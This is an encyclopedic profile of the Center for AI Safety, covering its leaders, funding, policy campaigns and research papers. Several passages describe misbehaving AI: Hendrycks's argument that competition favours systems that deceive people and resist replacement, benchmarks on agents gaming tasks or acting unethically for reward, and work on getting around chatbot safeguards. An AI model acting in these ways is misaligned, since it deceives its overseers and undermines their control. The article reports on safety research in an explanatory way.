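# The people of the Center for AI Safety: leaders, researchers and former staff

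## Who founded and who runs the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence, which include catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. Hendrycks had just finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang organized training programs for new AI safety researchers. Hendrycks has run CAIS since its founding. The rest of the leadership has changed a good deal, most of all in June 2026, when CAIS announced a president, a head of public engagement and a vice president of operations within four weeks and set up a second organization in Washington.

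In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) divided its work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research includes benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that measure AI models), methods for bypassing the safeguards of chatbots, and essays on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Field-building means helping other people do safety research. Experiments on large models are expensive, so since February 2023 CAIS has given outside researchers free use of a computer cluster. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it and produced 109 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024). CAIS has also published a textbook, taught online courses and hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. In its advocacy, CAIS advises governments, writes for the public and works on legislation through a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund.

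### The founding and the 2023 statement

CAIS was formed in April 2022 and had five employees that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile built on the nonprofit's tax filings. It took in $6.66 million in 2022 and spent $816,760. The two largest grants in the profile, $5.16 million and $4.03 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. With that money, the five employees ran a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which drew more than 140 papers. They also ran a contest in detecting trojans (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an AI model) and started the philosophy fellowship.

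Few people outside the field had heard of CAIS before May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME counted more than 500 prominent signers in a profile of Hendrycks later that year, and the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* now gives a figure of over 700. More importantly, the signers included the heads of three leading AI companies, who were warning about the technology they were building: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed.

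Governments responded quickly to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", reporters asked the White House press secretary about it, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the statement had made extinction risk an acceptable subject of public discussion, though it was judging its own work, and other factors in 2023 also made the subject more acceptable.

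### Oliver Zhang

Hendrycks became the public face of CAIS, and far less is on record about his co-founder, Zhang. Before CAIS, Zhang worked on programs for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. These included hackathons and summer research programs, according to the ARM Fund, a grantmaker in AI safety.

Online profiles often credit Zhang with co-founding MATS, a training program that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Two early documents show that Zhang helped to start the program with at least one other person, though neither uses the word "cofounder". In December 2021, ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021) announced on a research forum, in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, that SERI had been running a trial of the program for six weeks. ozhang is Zhang, evhub is Hubinger,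 and Victor W is Viktor Warlop. When the ARM Fund later paid for a second round, it described Warlop and Zhang as having run the first.

Some of the same profiles call him managing director of CAIS, but that title is unconfirmed. The data from CAIS's 2022 tax filing list him as co-founder with pay of $0, compared with $119,465 for Hendrycks. In June 2024, InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* recorded that CAIS's own About page also listed him as co-founder and gave him no other title. Neither entry describes his duties. He may have organized the workshop, contest and fellowship on which CAIS spent much of its first year, but this is a guess based on his experience running programs for junior researchers. His pay doesn't show how much he worked, since an unpaid founder may work full time or hardly at all.

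It is unknown whether Zhang still has a role at CAIS. The last dated record of him there is the June 2024 About page. CAIS did not mention him in any of its three leadership announcements of June 2026, and he is not an author of any of the recent papers on its home page. He may have left, or he may keep the title of co-founder without working there.

### Appointments from 2025 to 2026

**Josué Estrada** became chief operating officer in 2025. He was not the first to hold the title, since Cause IQ also lists Bri Treece in that role. Estrada had previously been chief operating officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, and before that of Salesforce.org, the software company's charitable arm. The Center for AI Safety put him in charge of "organizational strategy and operations" and of raising long-term money from foundations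 and from wealthy individuals in technology. The announcement is undated but was online by October 2025.

**Devin Kim** became president on June 2, 2026. He had been an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where Hendrycks became safety adviser in 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim led xAI's work on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the stage after a model's main training when developers shape its behavior. Earlier he was an engineer at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and worked on trust and safety systems. Before the announcement, he had already co-written two CAIS papers, one on the wellbeing of AI systems (April 28) and one on political manipulation by them (May 21).

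**Rochelle Nadhiri** followed on June 8 as head of public engagement. She had been head of communications at the stock-trading company Robinhood, and at Meta she managed a two-year, $50 million fund for outside research and programs on the metaverse. The Center for AI Safety (2026) put her in charge of media relations, "narrative strategy" and all public-facing communications, to reach people outside the technical community.

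CAIS had tried to fill much the same role a year earlier. In May 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* presented Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning journalist and the host of a podcast on AI risk, as CAIS's national spokesperson. He did not stay long. In *dirk's quick takes*, the forum user dirk wrote that CAIS had fired him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. This account is second-hand, based on a tweet by the podcaster Liron Shapira. One commenter in the thread cited a tweet from CAIS and took it to mean either that CAIS was bowing to public pressure or that it had not expected such remarks from Sherman and thought them grounds for dismissal. The Center for AI Safety's *Director of Public Engagement* (2025), a job advertisement posted on June 4, 2025,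 within weeks of Sherman's arrival, is consistent with an early departure.

**Phil Lau** became vice president of operations on June 29, 2026, overseeing CAIS's "core Operations and Program teams" (Center for AI Safety, 2026). CAIS introduced him as a former Google executive, though his most recent job was as chief operating officer of a digital design agency. At Google, he had been head of operations for a research and development group working on environmental sustainability and the workplace.

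Estrada had most likely left CAIS by the time it appointed Lau. Of the duties Estrada received in 2025, CAIS gave organizational strategy to Kim on June 2 and operations to Lau on June 29. CAIS didn't mention Estrada in either announcement, and it would be odd to bring in a vice president to run operations without mentioning the chief operating officer above him. But no notice of Estrada's departure has surfaced, and he could have stayed on to raise money, a duty that CAIS did not reassign.

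The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Newsroom* for 2026 lists the arrivals of Kim, Nadhiri and Lau but no departures. Most organizations do the same, since resignations make poor publicity. A list of leaders drawn from press releases will therefore tend to include people who have left, and a lack of news about someone is weak evidence of whether they are still there.

### How the president and the executive director divide the work

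Hendrycks remains executive director, but the Center for AI Safety announced on June 2 that Kim would lead its "research mission, organizational strategy, and growing engagement" with the policy, national security and AI communities, and would also strengthen its field-building. Taken literally, that is most of an executive director's job. The center did not specify in the announcement who Kim reports to or which duties Hendrycks keeps.

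CAIS called the presidency newly created, yet the 2022 tax data list Hendrycks as president. The two uses are compatible because a nonprofit has to name its corporate officers to the tax authorities, and "president" is a common label for the senior one, whatever that person's working title is. In 2026, CAIS created a full-time management job with that title.

People's actions before and after June 2026 are more informative than their titles. Hendrycks supplied the welcoming quotation when CAIS hired Sherman and Estrada in 2025, while Kim supplied the one for Nadhiri and Lau. The post that Nadhiri took had reported to the executive director when CAIS advertised it early in 2026 in *Head of Public Engagement / Communications*. By May, CAIS was also looking for a chief of staff to the president, someone to connect the leadership team and see projects through. So Kim seems to have taken over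 much of the day-to-day management.

On September 28, 2026, almost four months after Kim received the "research mission", CAIS published *CheatBench*, a benchmark for catching AI agents that game their tasks. Kim is not among its thirteen authors, and Hendrycks is listed last, the place that machine-learning papers usually reserve for the senior researcher. One paper is limited evidence, but it suggests that Hendrycks still directs at least part of the research himself. Kim's "research mission" may mean deciding what CAIS funds and staffs, while being less involved in the experiments.

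### The Action Fund, the Frontier Security Institute and the board

Two other organizations employ people under the CAIS name. The older is the CAIS Action Fund, which dates from July 2023. It is a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may lobby much more freely than a charity such as CAIS. Its executive director is Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress and the only person listed on its *Action Fund Team* page. The fund had two employees in 2023, according to tax data on Intellispect. The same data show that it was closely tied to CAIS at the start. Hendrycks was its president, working five hours a week without pay, and Treece was its secretary, working fifteen unpaid hours a week. Kelsey Lawler was treasurer until December 2023, when Anthony Barrett took over.

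The Action Fund is best known for co-sponsoring SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. CAIS says the fund also helped win $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute that year. The fund's policy lead and senior counsel, Brian McGrail, was previously senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Lawfare's *Brian McGrail*.

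The Frontier Security Institute (FSI), which CAIS announced on the same day as Kim, is meant to link AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a US Navy surface warfare officer and commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. He later worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and for Exiger, a supply-chain risk company. CAIS describes him as a former adviser to the secretary of defense on China and technology security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Isaac A. Harris* specifies that he advised the under secretary of defense for policy, a rank or two lower. That biography also has the heading "Executive Director, CAIS Federal", perhaps an earlier name for the institute.

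Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, has served as acting US secretary of commerce. Aaron Frank, who directs research, is a computational social scientist formerly at the RAND Corporation. Susan Malandrino, who runs communications, advised the president of the international Red Cross federation. In July 2026 the Frontier Security Institute added 14 fellows, including former CIA analysts and a professional wargame designer. The fellows advise the institute but are not on its staff.

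Whether the staff of the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) count as CAIS people depends on how FSI is described. FSI's *The Team* calls it an "independently governed affiliate" that CAIS funds, with its own leadership and editorial standards. *Isaac A. Harris*, Harris's biography at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls it "a CAIS organization" and a 501(c)(3), the tax status of a charity. Both descriptions can be true, since CAIS created and funds FSI, but Harris and his colleagues there do not appear to answer to Kim.

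Little is public about the board of CAIS itself. One member is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has since put much of his money into work on existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. He also co-founded that institute and sits on its board. In July 2024 he was on a panel with Hendrycks at the event that launched CAIS and the Action Fund in Washington.

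Below the leadership, Laura Hiscott and Alice Blair write CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter, which had more than 24,000 subscribers by the end of 2024. Both also co-wrote *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, a May 2026 CAIS paper with eight authors, and Blair co-wrote at least three others.

### How many people work there

CAIS had five employees in 2022 and, by TIME's count, "more than a dozen" in 2023. There are no later figures. The annual reviews for 2023 and 2024 list papers, events and subscribers in detail, but not headcount.

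CAIS's finances give a rough idea of the size of its staff. Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another profile built on tax data, puts 2024 revenue at $10.2 million, about 50% more than in 2022. Its list of the best-paid posts includes an executive director at $321,000, a policy lead at $213,000 and three research engineers at between $144,000 and $192,000. At such salaries, that budget could pay for a few dozen people after computing and event costs. The job board that advertised Sherman's old post in 2025 listed CAIS as having 51 to 200 employees, but such brackets are crude and may include interns, fellows or Action Fund staff. There is no count for 2026, and the author lists of CAIS's papers can't supply one because many of the people on them work elsewhere.

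## Dan Hendrycks: research, company advisory posts and public positions

From 2023 until November 18, 2026, Hendrycks advised AI companies on safety while running CAIS, a nonprofit that warned the public about their products and campaigned for laws to restrain them. On the day he gave up his advisory posts, CAIS published a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He reached that position after doing technical research, making several arguments about why AI is dangerous and trying once, unsuccessfully, to get legislation passed.

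### Education and the GELU

Hendrycks earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, where Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song supervised him. He has said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped turn him toward AI safety. Much of his early research dealt with how models fail, for example on inputs unlike their training data. He also led the work on MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge.

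In 2016, while still an undergraduate, Hendrycks proposed his most widely used invention, the Gaussian Error Linear Unit (GELU), with Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. GELU is an activation function. Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number, x, and the activation function determines how much of x to pass on. Without this step, a network with many layers could do no more than a network with one layer.

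The standard choice in 2016 was the ReLU, which passes on x if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The GELU replaces that hard cutoff with a gradual one:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. For x = 2, that probability is about 0.98, so the unit outputs 1.95, nearly the whole input. For x = −2, it is about 0.02, and the output is −0.05, close to zero. The function curves smoothly between these two points.

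Hendrycks and Gimpel got the formula from dropout, a training method that sets some units to zero at random so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. In their variation, a unit keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero, so larger values are more likely to be kept. The GELU is the unit's average output, x · Φ(x).

The measured gains were modest. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, the error rate was 20.7% with the GELU and 21.8% with the ReLU. The GELU spread mainly because OpenAI built it into the first GPT in 2018, Google built it into BERT the same year, and many researchers copied those designs. Many newer language models use a function based on x · σ(x), where σ is another S-shaped curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also described x · σ(x) in the GELU paper.

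### Competition and selfish AI

In March 2023, two months before the CAIS statement on extinction, Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, if its members vary, traits carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants spread more than others. In his view, AI systems meet all three conditions because there are many of them, developers build new ones from the data, code and designs of old ones, and customers copy whichever work best.

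Hendrycks argued that a company that hands more decisions to its AI systems, and puts fewer limits on them, will often beat a more careful rival. Over time, such competition would favor systems that gain influence, resist being replaced and deceive people when deception is useful. He called these systems "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. He doubted that the forces behind altruism in animals would protect people. Animals help their relatives, but humans are not relatives of AI systems. Animals also help those who can return the favor, but humans may eventually have little to offer AI systems.

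The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is much closer to the breeding of dogs than to the natural evolution of wolves. People bred dogs for docility, and AI developers can likewise choose to copy obedient systems. They argue that even fierce competition need not reward selfishness if customers want machines that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

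This is a good objection to the claim that selection alone will produce selfish machines, but it is weaker against the part of the argument about companies. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a developer may not be able to tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient in tests. A developer who stops to find out may also lose customers to one who doesn't. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much control developers keep over what they select for.

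### Deterrence between states

Two years later, Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that if a state is close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project. If the project succeeds, that state could dominate the rest, and if its builders lose control, everyone is in danger.

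States also have ways to stop a rival's AI project. Spies can steal plans, hackers can quietly spoil a training run, and if those fail, a state can attack the data center or its power supply. Because each state can expect this response, each should be deterred from making an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they wanted states to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build large data centers away from cities. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and the weights of powerful models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) away from terrorists.

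Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made perhaps the most damaging objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Deterrence works only if states can see what they are trying to deter. A missile launch is easy to see, but a dangerous AI project may look much like ordinary commercial research, and an advance in algorithms may not change the number of chips or the size of a building. A state could therefore miss the decisive project or bomb a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics of the strategy that AI companies are easy to spy on and that deterrence can work without perfect information. The first point is plausible today, but it creates a problem for the strategy, because the security that protects models from terrorists also makes it harder for rival states to see what companies are doing.

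### Utilitarians at AI companies

By September 2026, Hendrycks had warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems can be happy and are easy to copy, a future with trillions of them could contain far more wellbeing than any human future. On that view, the end of humanity might be acceptable if it led to such a future. Hendrycks is concerned about people who would trade human survival for AI wellbeing. He does not seem to object to the idea that AI systems could have wellbeing, since CAIS published a paper on the subject in April 2026.

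Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had published a possible answer in 2021, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They compared a future in which digital minds get all resources with one in which digital minds get 99.99% and humans get the rest. A strict utilitarian would rate the second almost as highly as the first, and it would be vastly better for humans. So a utilitarian with even slight doubts about the theory has a strong reason to keep humanity alive. This shows that utilitarians need not want extinction, but it doesn't settle how much risk of extinction they would accept to reach the better future sooner, which is the risk Hendrycks fears.

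It is harder to say how common such views are inside the companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. But effective altruists are not all utilitarians, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. To show that the philosophy endangers people, Hendrycks would need to identify a decision that a company made because of it, and outsiders rarely learn the reasons for companies' decisions.

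### The advisory posts

Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI when Elon Musk founded it in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no equity. In November 2024, he also took a similar post at Scale AI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that his pay there was $12 a year, or "12x my xAI role", again without equity, though some profiles give the figure as one dollar. He said he had already been working with Scale for a year on research and model testing.

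Hendrycks may have held other advisory posts. When he appeared at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, the moderator said he had advised "several" AI companies. Meta may have been one, since his co-author Wang moved there from Scale in June 2025, but no dated announcement or terms for a post at Meta have been found.

Because his salaries were token, Hendrycks had little to gain financially from treating these companies leniently. Some conflicts of interest remained, because an adviser who publicly criticizes a company may lose access to it, and Scale was also a CAIS research partner.

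Little is known about what his advice changed. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so if he had urged it to, he had not succeeded. The following month, xAI published a risk management framework that used MASK, an honesty test developed by CAIS and Scale, to help set its standards for release. The use of MASK is the clearest public sign of his influence, though xAI's engineers could have chosen the test without him.

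Press reports and Hendrycks's own writings can't show how much he has influenced the companies he has advised. An adviser works mainly in private conversations, and his most useful work may be talking a company out of something the public never hears about. Outsiders also can't tell how often the companies ignored him.

### Gray Swan and SB 1047

The conflict of interest that caused Hendrycks the most trouble involved his investment in Gray Swan AI, which was developing tools for auditing the risks of AI models. He held the investment in 2024, when he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, the California bill that the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors.

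Critics said Hendrycks stood to profit from a law he had helped write. He responded on X that he would divest from Gray Swan and continue as an unpaid adviser, Goldman reports.

The charge was partly fair, because a law that requires audits creates demand for auditing tools, and Hendrycks had a stake in a company that might sell them. But the stake is a much less convincing explanation for why he supported the bill. He had been warning about AI catastrophes for years before Gray Swan existed, and he was willing to give up the stake when it became a problem. His promise to divest answered the financial complaint, although there is no public record of when he completed the sale.

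The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, arguing that it would stifle innovation. It passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

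CAIS first said that it had "joined" a coalition, in its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures. The second description is better, because the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS.

The coalition is unusually broad, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. John Sherman, who was briefly CAIS's spokesperson in 2025, signed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the CAIS statement in 2023, but in 2026 his company was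 the target.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out the charges that CAIS made in its announcement:

- **Self-improving AI.** Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- **Weaker pledges.** In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules.
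- **Lobbying.** Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The record on lobbying is more mixed than CAIS's charge suggests. Anthropic asked California to narrow SB 1047 in 2024, but after lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, the company endorsed SB 53, the state's next attempt at an AI safety law. The charge about the safety pledges is stronger, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if competitors don't, which is when such a promise matters most.

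Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement point by point. A spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. The underlying idea is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for cautious people to lead its development. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

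Hendrycks's career complicates his argument. For three years he advised xAI, which was also racing to build more powerful AI. He presumably thought he could make it safer from within, which is the reason many people at Anthropic would give for working there. He could reply that xAI did not use his role to present itself as the safe choice, and the statement is aimed mainly at Anthropic's claim to be different. But if good intentions do not excuse taking part in the race, the same applies to advising a competitor in it.

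That may be why he left the posts when he did. An adviser to xAI who organized a campaign against one of its main rivals just before that rival's stock market debut would have faced a more serious accusation than the one over Gray Swan. This is an inference from the timing, and he may equally have left because he concluded that his advice was not working.

### The call for a pause

Later on November 18, Hendrycks took part in a panel at the DealBook Summit in New York, where the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been advising AI companies until hours earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, developers could still train narrow systems, such as voice models or Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They could also keep selling access to their existing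 models while making them more reliable and harder to misuse.

This was a considerable change from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which he and his co-authors had set aside a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic, partly because states could not count on their rivals to observe it. On the panel, he said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." SB 1047 is the obvious example of the rules he meant. Much of the industry fought it even though it would have let companies keep training larger models as long as they took precautions.

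Hendrycks also said the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI and had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly. He had been more cautious eight days earlier in *AISN #85*, an issue of the newsletter he co-writes (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). He and Hiscott noted that a political action committee backing AI regulation had won all six races it spent money on, and that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks thought it was unclear how much AI had affected the results. Voters who dislike data centers also may not want a halt to research.

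Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends on how small a training run the ban has to cover. The largest runs need huge numbers of specialized chips in a few enormous buildings, which inspectors could monitor without watching the public. In AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Hendrycks's essay on utilitarianism, Felix Choussat has proposed that the United States and China give auditors full access to their major AI companies.

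The difficulty would grow with time. As methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a government that wanted to hold capabilities fixed would have to keep lowering the limit. An indefinite pause could begin with inspections of a few companies and end with checks on thousands of ordinary data centers, which is much closer to what Hodak fears.

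## The researchers and the papers they led

Hendrycks is the last author of most CAIS papers, and other people usually led the work. Some of them had worked with him long before CAIS existed. CAIS's dated list of papers, *AI Safety Research*, goes back to 2016 because it includes what Hendrycks published as a student. Mantas Mazeika first appears there as his co-author in December 2018, Steven Basart in July 2019 and Andy Zou in November 2019.

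### MMLU and the group behind it

In September 2020, Hendrycks, Zou, Basart, Mazeika and three other researchers released MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. Hendrycks and Zou were then at Berkeley, Basart at the University of Chicago and Mazeika at the University of Illinois.

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced a test of subjects that people have to study. Existing tests mostly covered everyday common sense, and models already scored close to humans on them. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from free practice exams. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, though they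 had to guess for exams without published scores.

By 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), so the test can no longer rank them. Researchers still use it to check that a change to a model has not damaged its general knowledge.

### Who counts as a CAIS researcher

On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work, and an asterisk marks people who contributed equally. Someone listed in the middle may have spent months programming or just taken part in a few conversations.

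A CAIS affiliation on a paper also doesn't prove that a researcher had a job there. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, CAIS said it had only 3.5 full-time researchers and several interns, and relied on outside collaborators. The request is undated but probably comes from 2024, since CAIS listed a benchmark from March 2024 as finished and a virology test from April 2025 as planned. Fifteen people gave CAIS as an affiliation on the March 2024 benchmark paper, and most of them were probably interns, students, part-time collaborators or staff with other duties.

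The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also list CAIS as an affiliation, alongside their universities, in *AI Wellbeing*. A forum summary of the paper credits the CAIS Philosophy Fellowship with supporting the research. Both were fellows, so they were affiliates rather than staff.

Author lists still help show when people were involved. Oliver Zhang, the co-founder, listed CAIS as his affiliation on a paper in February 2025. The latest other dated record of him there is the About page from eight months earlier.

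CAIS calls Mazeika a research scientist. Machine-written wikis call him and Thomas Woodside directors, but CAIS's own pages are a better source for job titles, and there is no reason to trust the wikis more on Woodside than on Mazeika.

### Thomas Woodside and the four sources of risk

Woodside's best-known CAIS paper contains no experiments. In June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in that order, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey for readers new to the subject. They sorted the ways that AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups, each with a different kind of cause:

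- **Malicious use** is intentional: someone uses AI to do harm.
- **An AI race** is structural: competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, even though this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organizational risks** are accidental: complex systems fail inside complex institutions.
- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause: the system itself pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

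Sorting by cause helps because the remedies differ. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may stop a terrorist, but it won't stop two companies from cutting corners to beat each other. The groups overlap in practice, since a company in a race is also more likely to have an accident.

Woodside was third of three authors, so the author order is no reason to credit him with the main idea. Earlier, he had been sixth of ten authors on the paper introducing MACHIAVELLI, an April 2023 benchmark that tests whether AI agents behave unethically to earn rewards in a game.

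### Andy Zou and the inside of a model

Zou was the sole first author of *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), where he listed both CAIS and Carnegie Mellon University as affiliations. Earlier that year he had led a paper on automated ways to get around chatbots' safeguards. The new paper was about whether researchers can tell from a model's internal activity if it is being honest, since its answers alone can't settle that.

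As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. One approach to understanding them is to trace individual units and the connections between them. Zou and colleagues thought this too slow for something as broad as honesty, and looked for patterns across the whole list instead. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Write prompts that differ in the concept of interest, for example by telling the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other.
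2. Record the model's internal activity on each prompt.
3. Find the direction, v, along which that activity differs most consistently.

Researchers read the concept in a new text by measuring how far the activity, h, lies along v. They can steer the model by replacing h with h + c·v, where c sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering also helps them check whether v captures honesty. If v has picked up something that merely accompanies honesty, such as a formal tone, pushing along it should not make answers more truthful.

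The methods made models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, they raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the model.

The approach has since become a research area. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps Zou's division into reading and control. The same year, CAIS researchers used the same kind of steering to make models more honest. Researchers have also looked for directions that represent more unusual concepts. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that found a "pain direction" in 25 models, which responds when a user repeatedly rejects a model's work.

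### Nathaniel Li and hazardous knowledge

Li worked on malicious use, the first of the four risks. He and Alexander Pan were joint first authors of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024). Li gave both CAIS and Berkeley as affiliations, and Pan only Berkeley. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, by the count on CAIS's list, about biological, chemical and computer security. The questions are a proxy in that they are meant to indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge without being a guide to using it.

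The paper also introduced an unlearning method, now usually called RMU, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Developers could instead train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users may find a way around the refusal, whereas they can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. It is difficult to remove dangerous knowledge without also damaging related knowledge, and a model that knew no biology would be no use to a doctor. Researchers therefore want a low score on WMDP and a high one on MMLU.

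Others have improved on the method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP and reports lower scores on it than RMU, with slightly higher scores on MMLU. But it tested two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, so its results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

A low WMDP score also doesn't prove that a model is safe. In the Manifund request, CAIS said that WMDP covers theory, and it proposed further tests of practical laboratory skills. Li and Long Phan co-wrote one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025, with other researchers.

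### Mantas Mazeika and what models prefer

Mantas Mazeika joined the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2024, according to the center's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). He had listed both CAIS and the University of Illinois as affiliations on Zou's paper in October 2023, so he was probably an affiliate before he joined the staff.

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*, a study of whether language models have values or only repeat scattered opinions from their training data. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then made 23 models choose between pairs of these events. Because a model may favor whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

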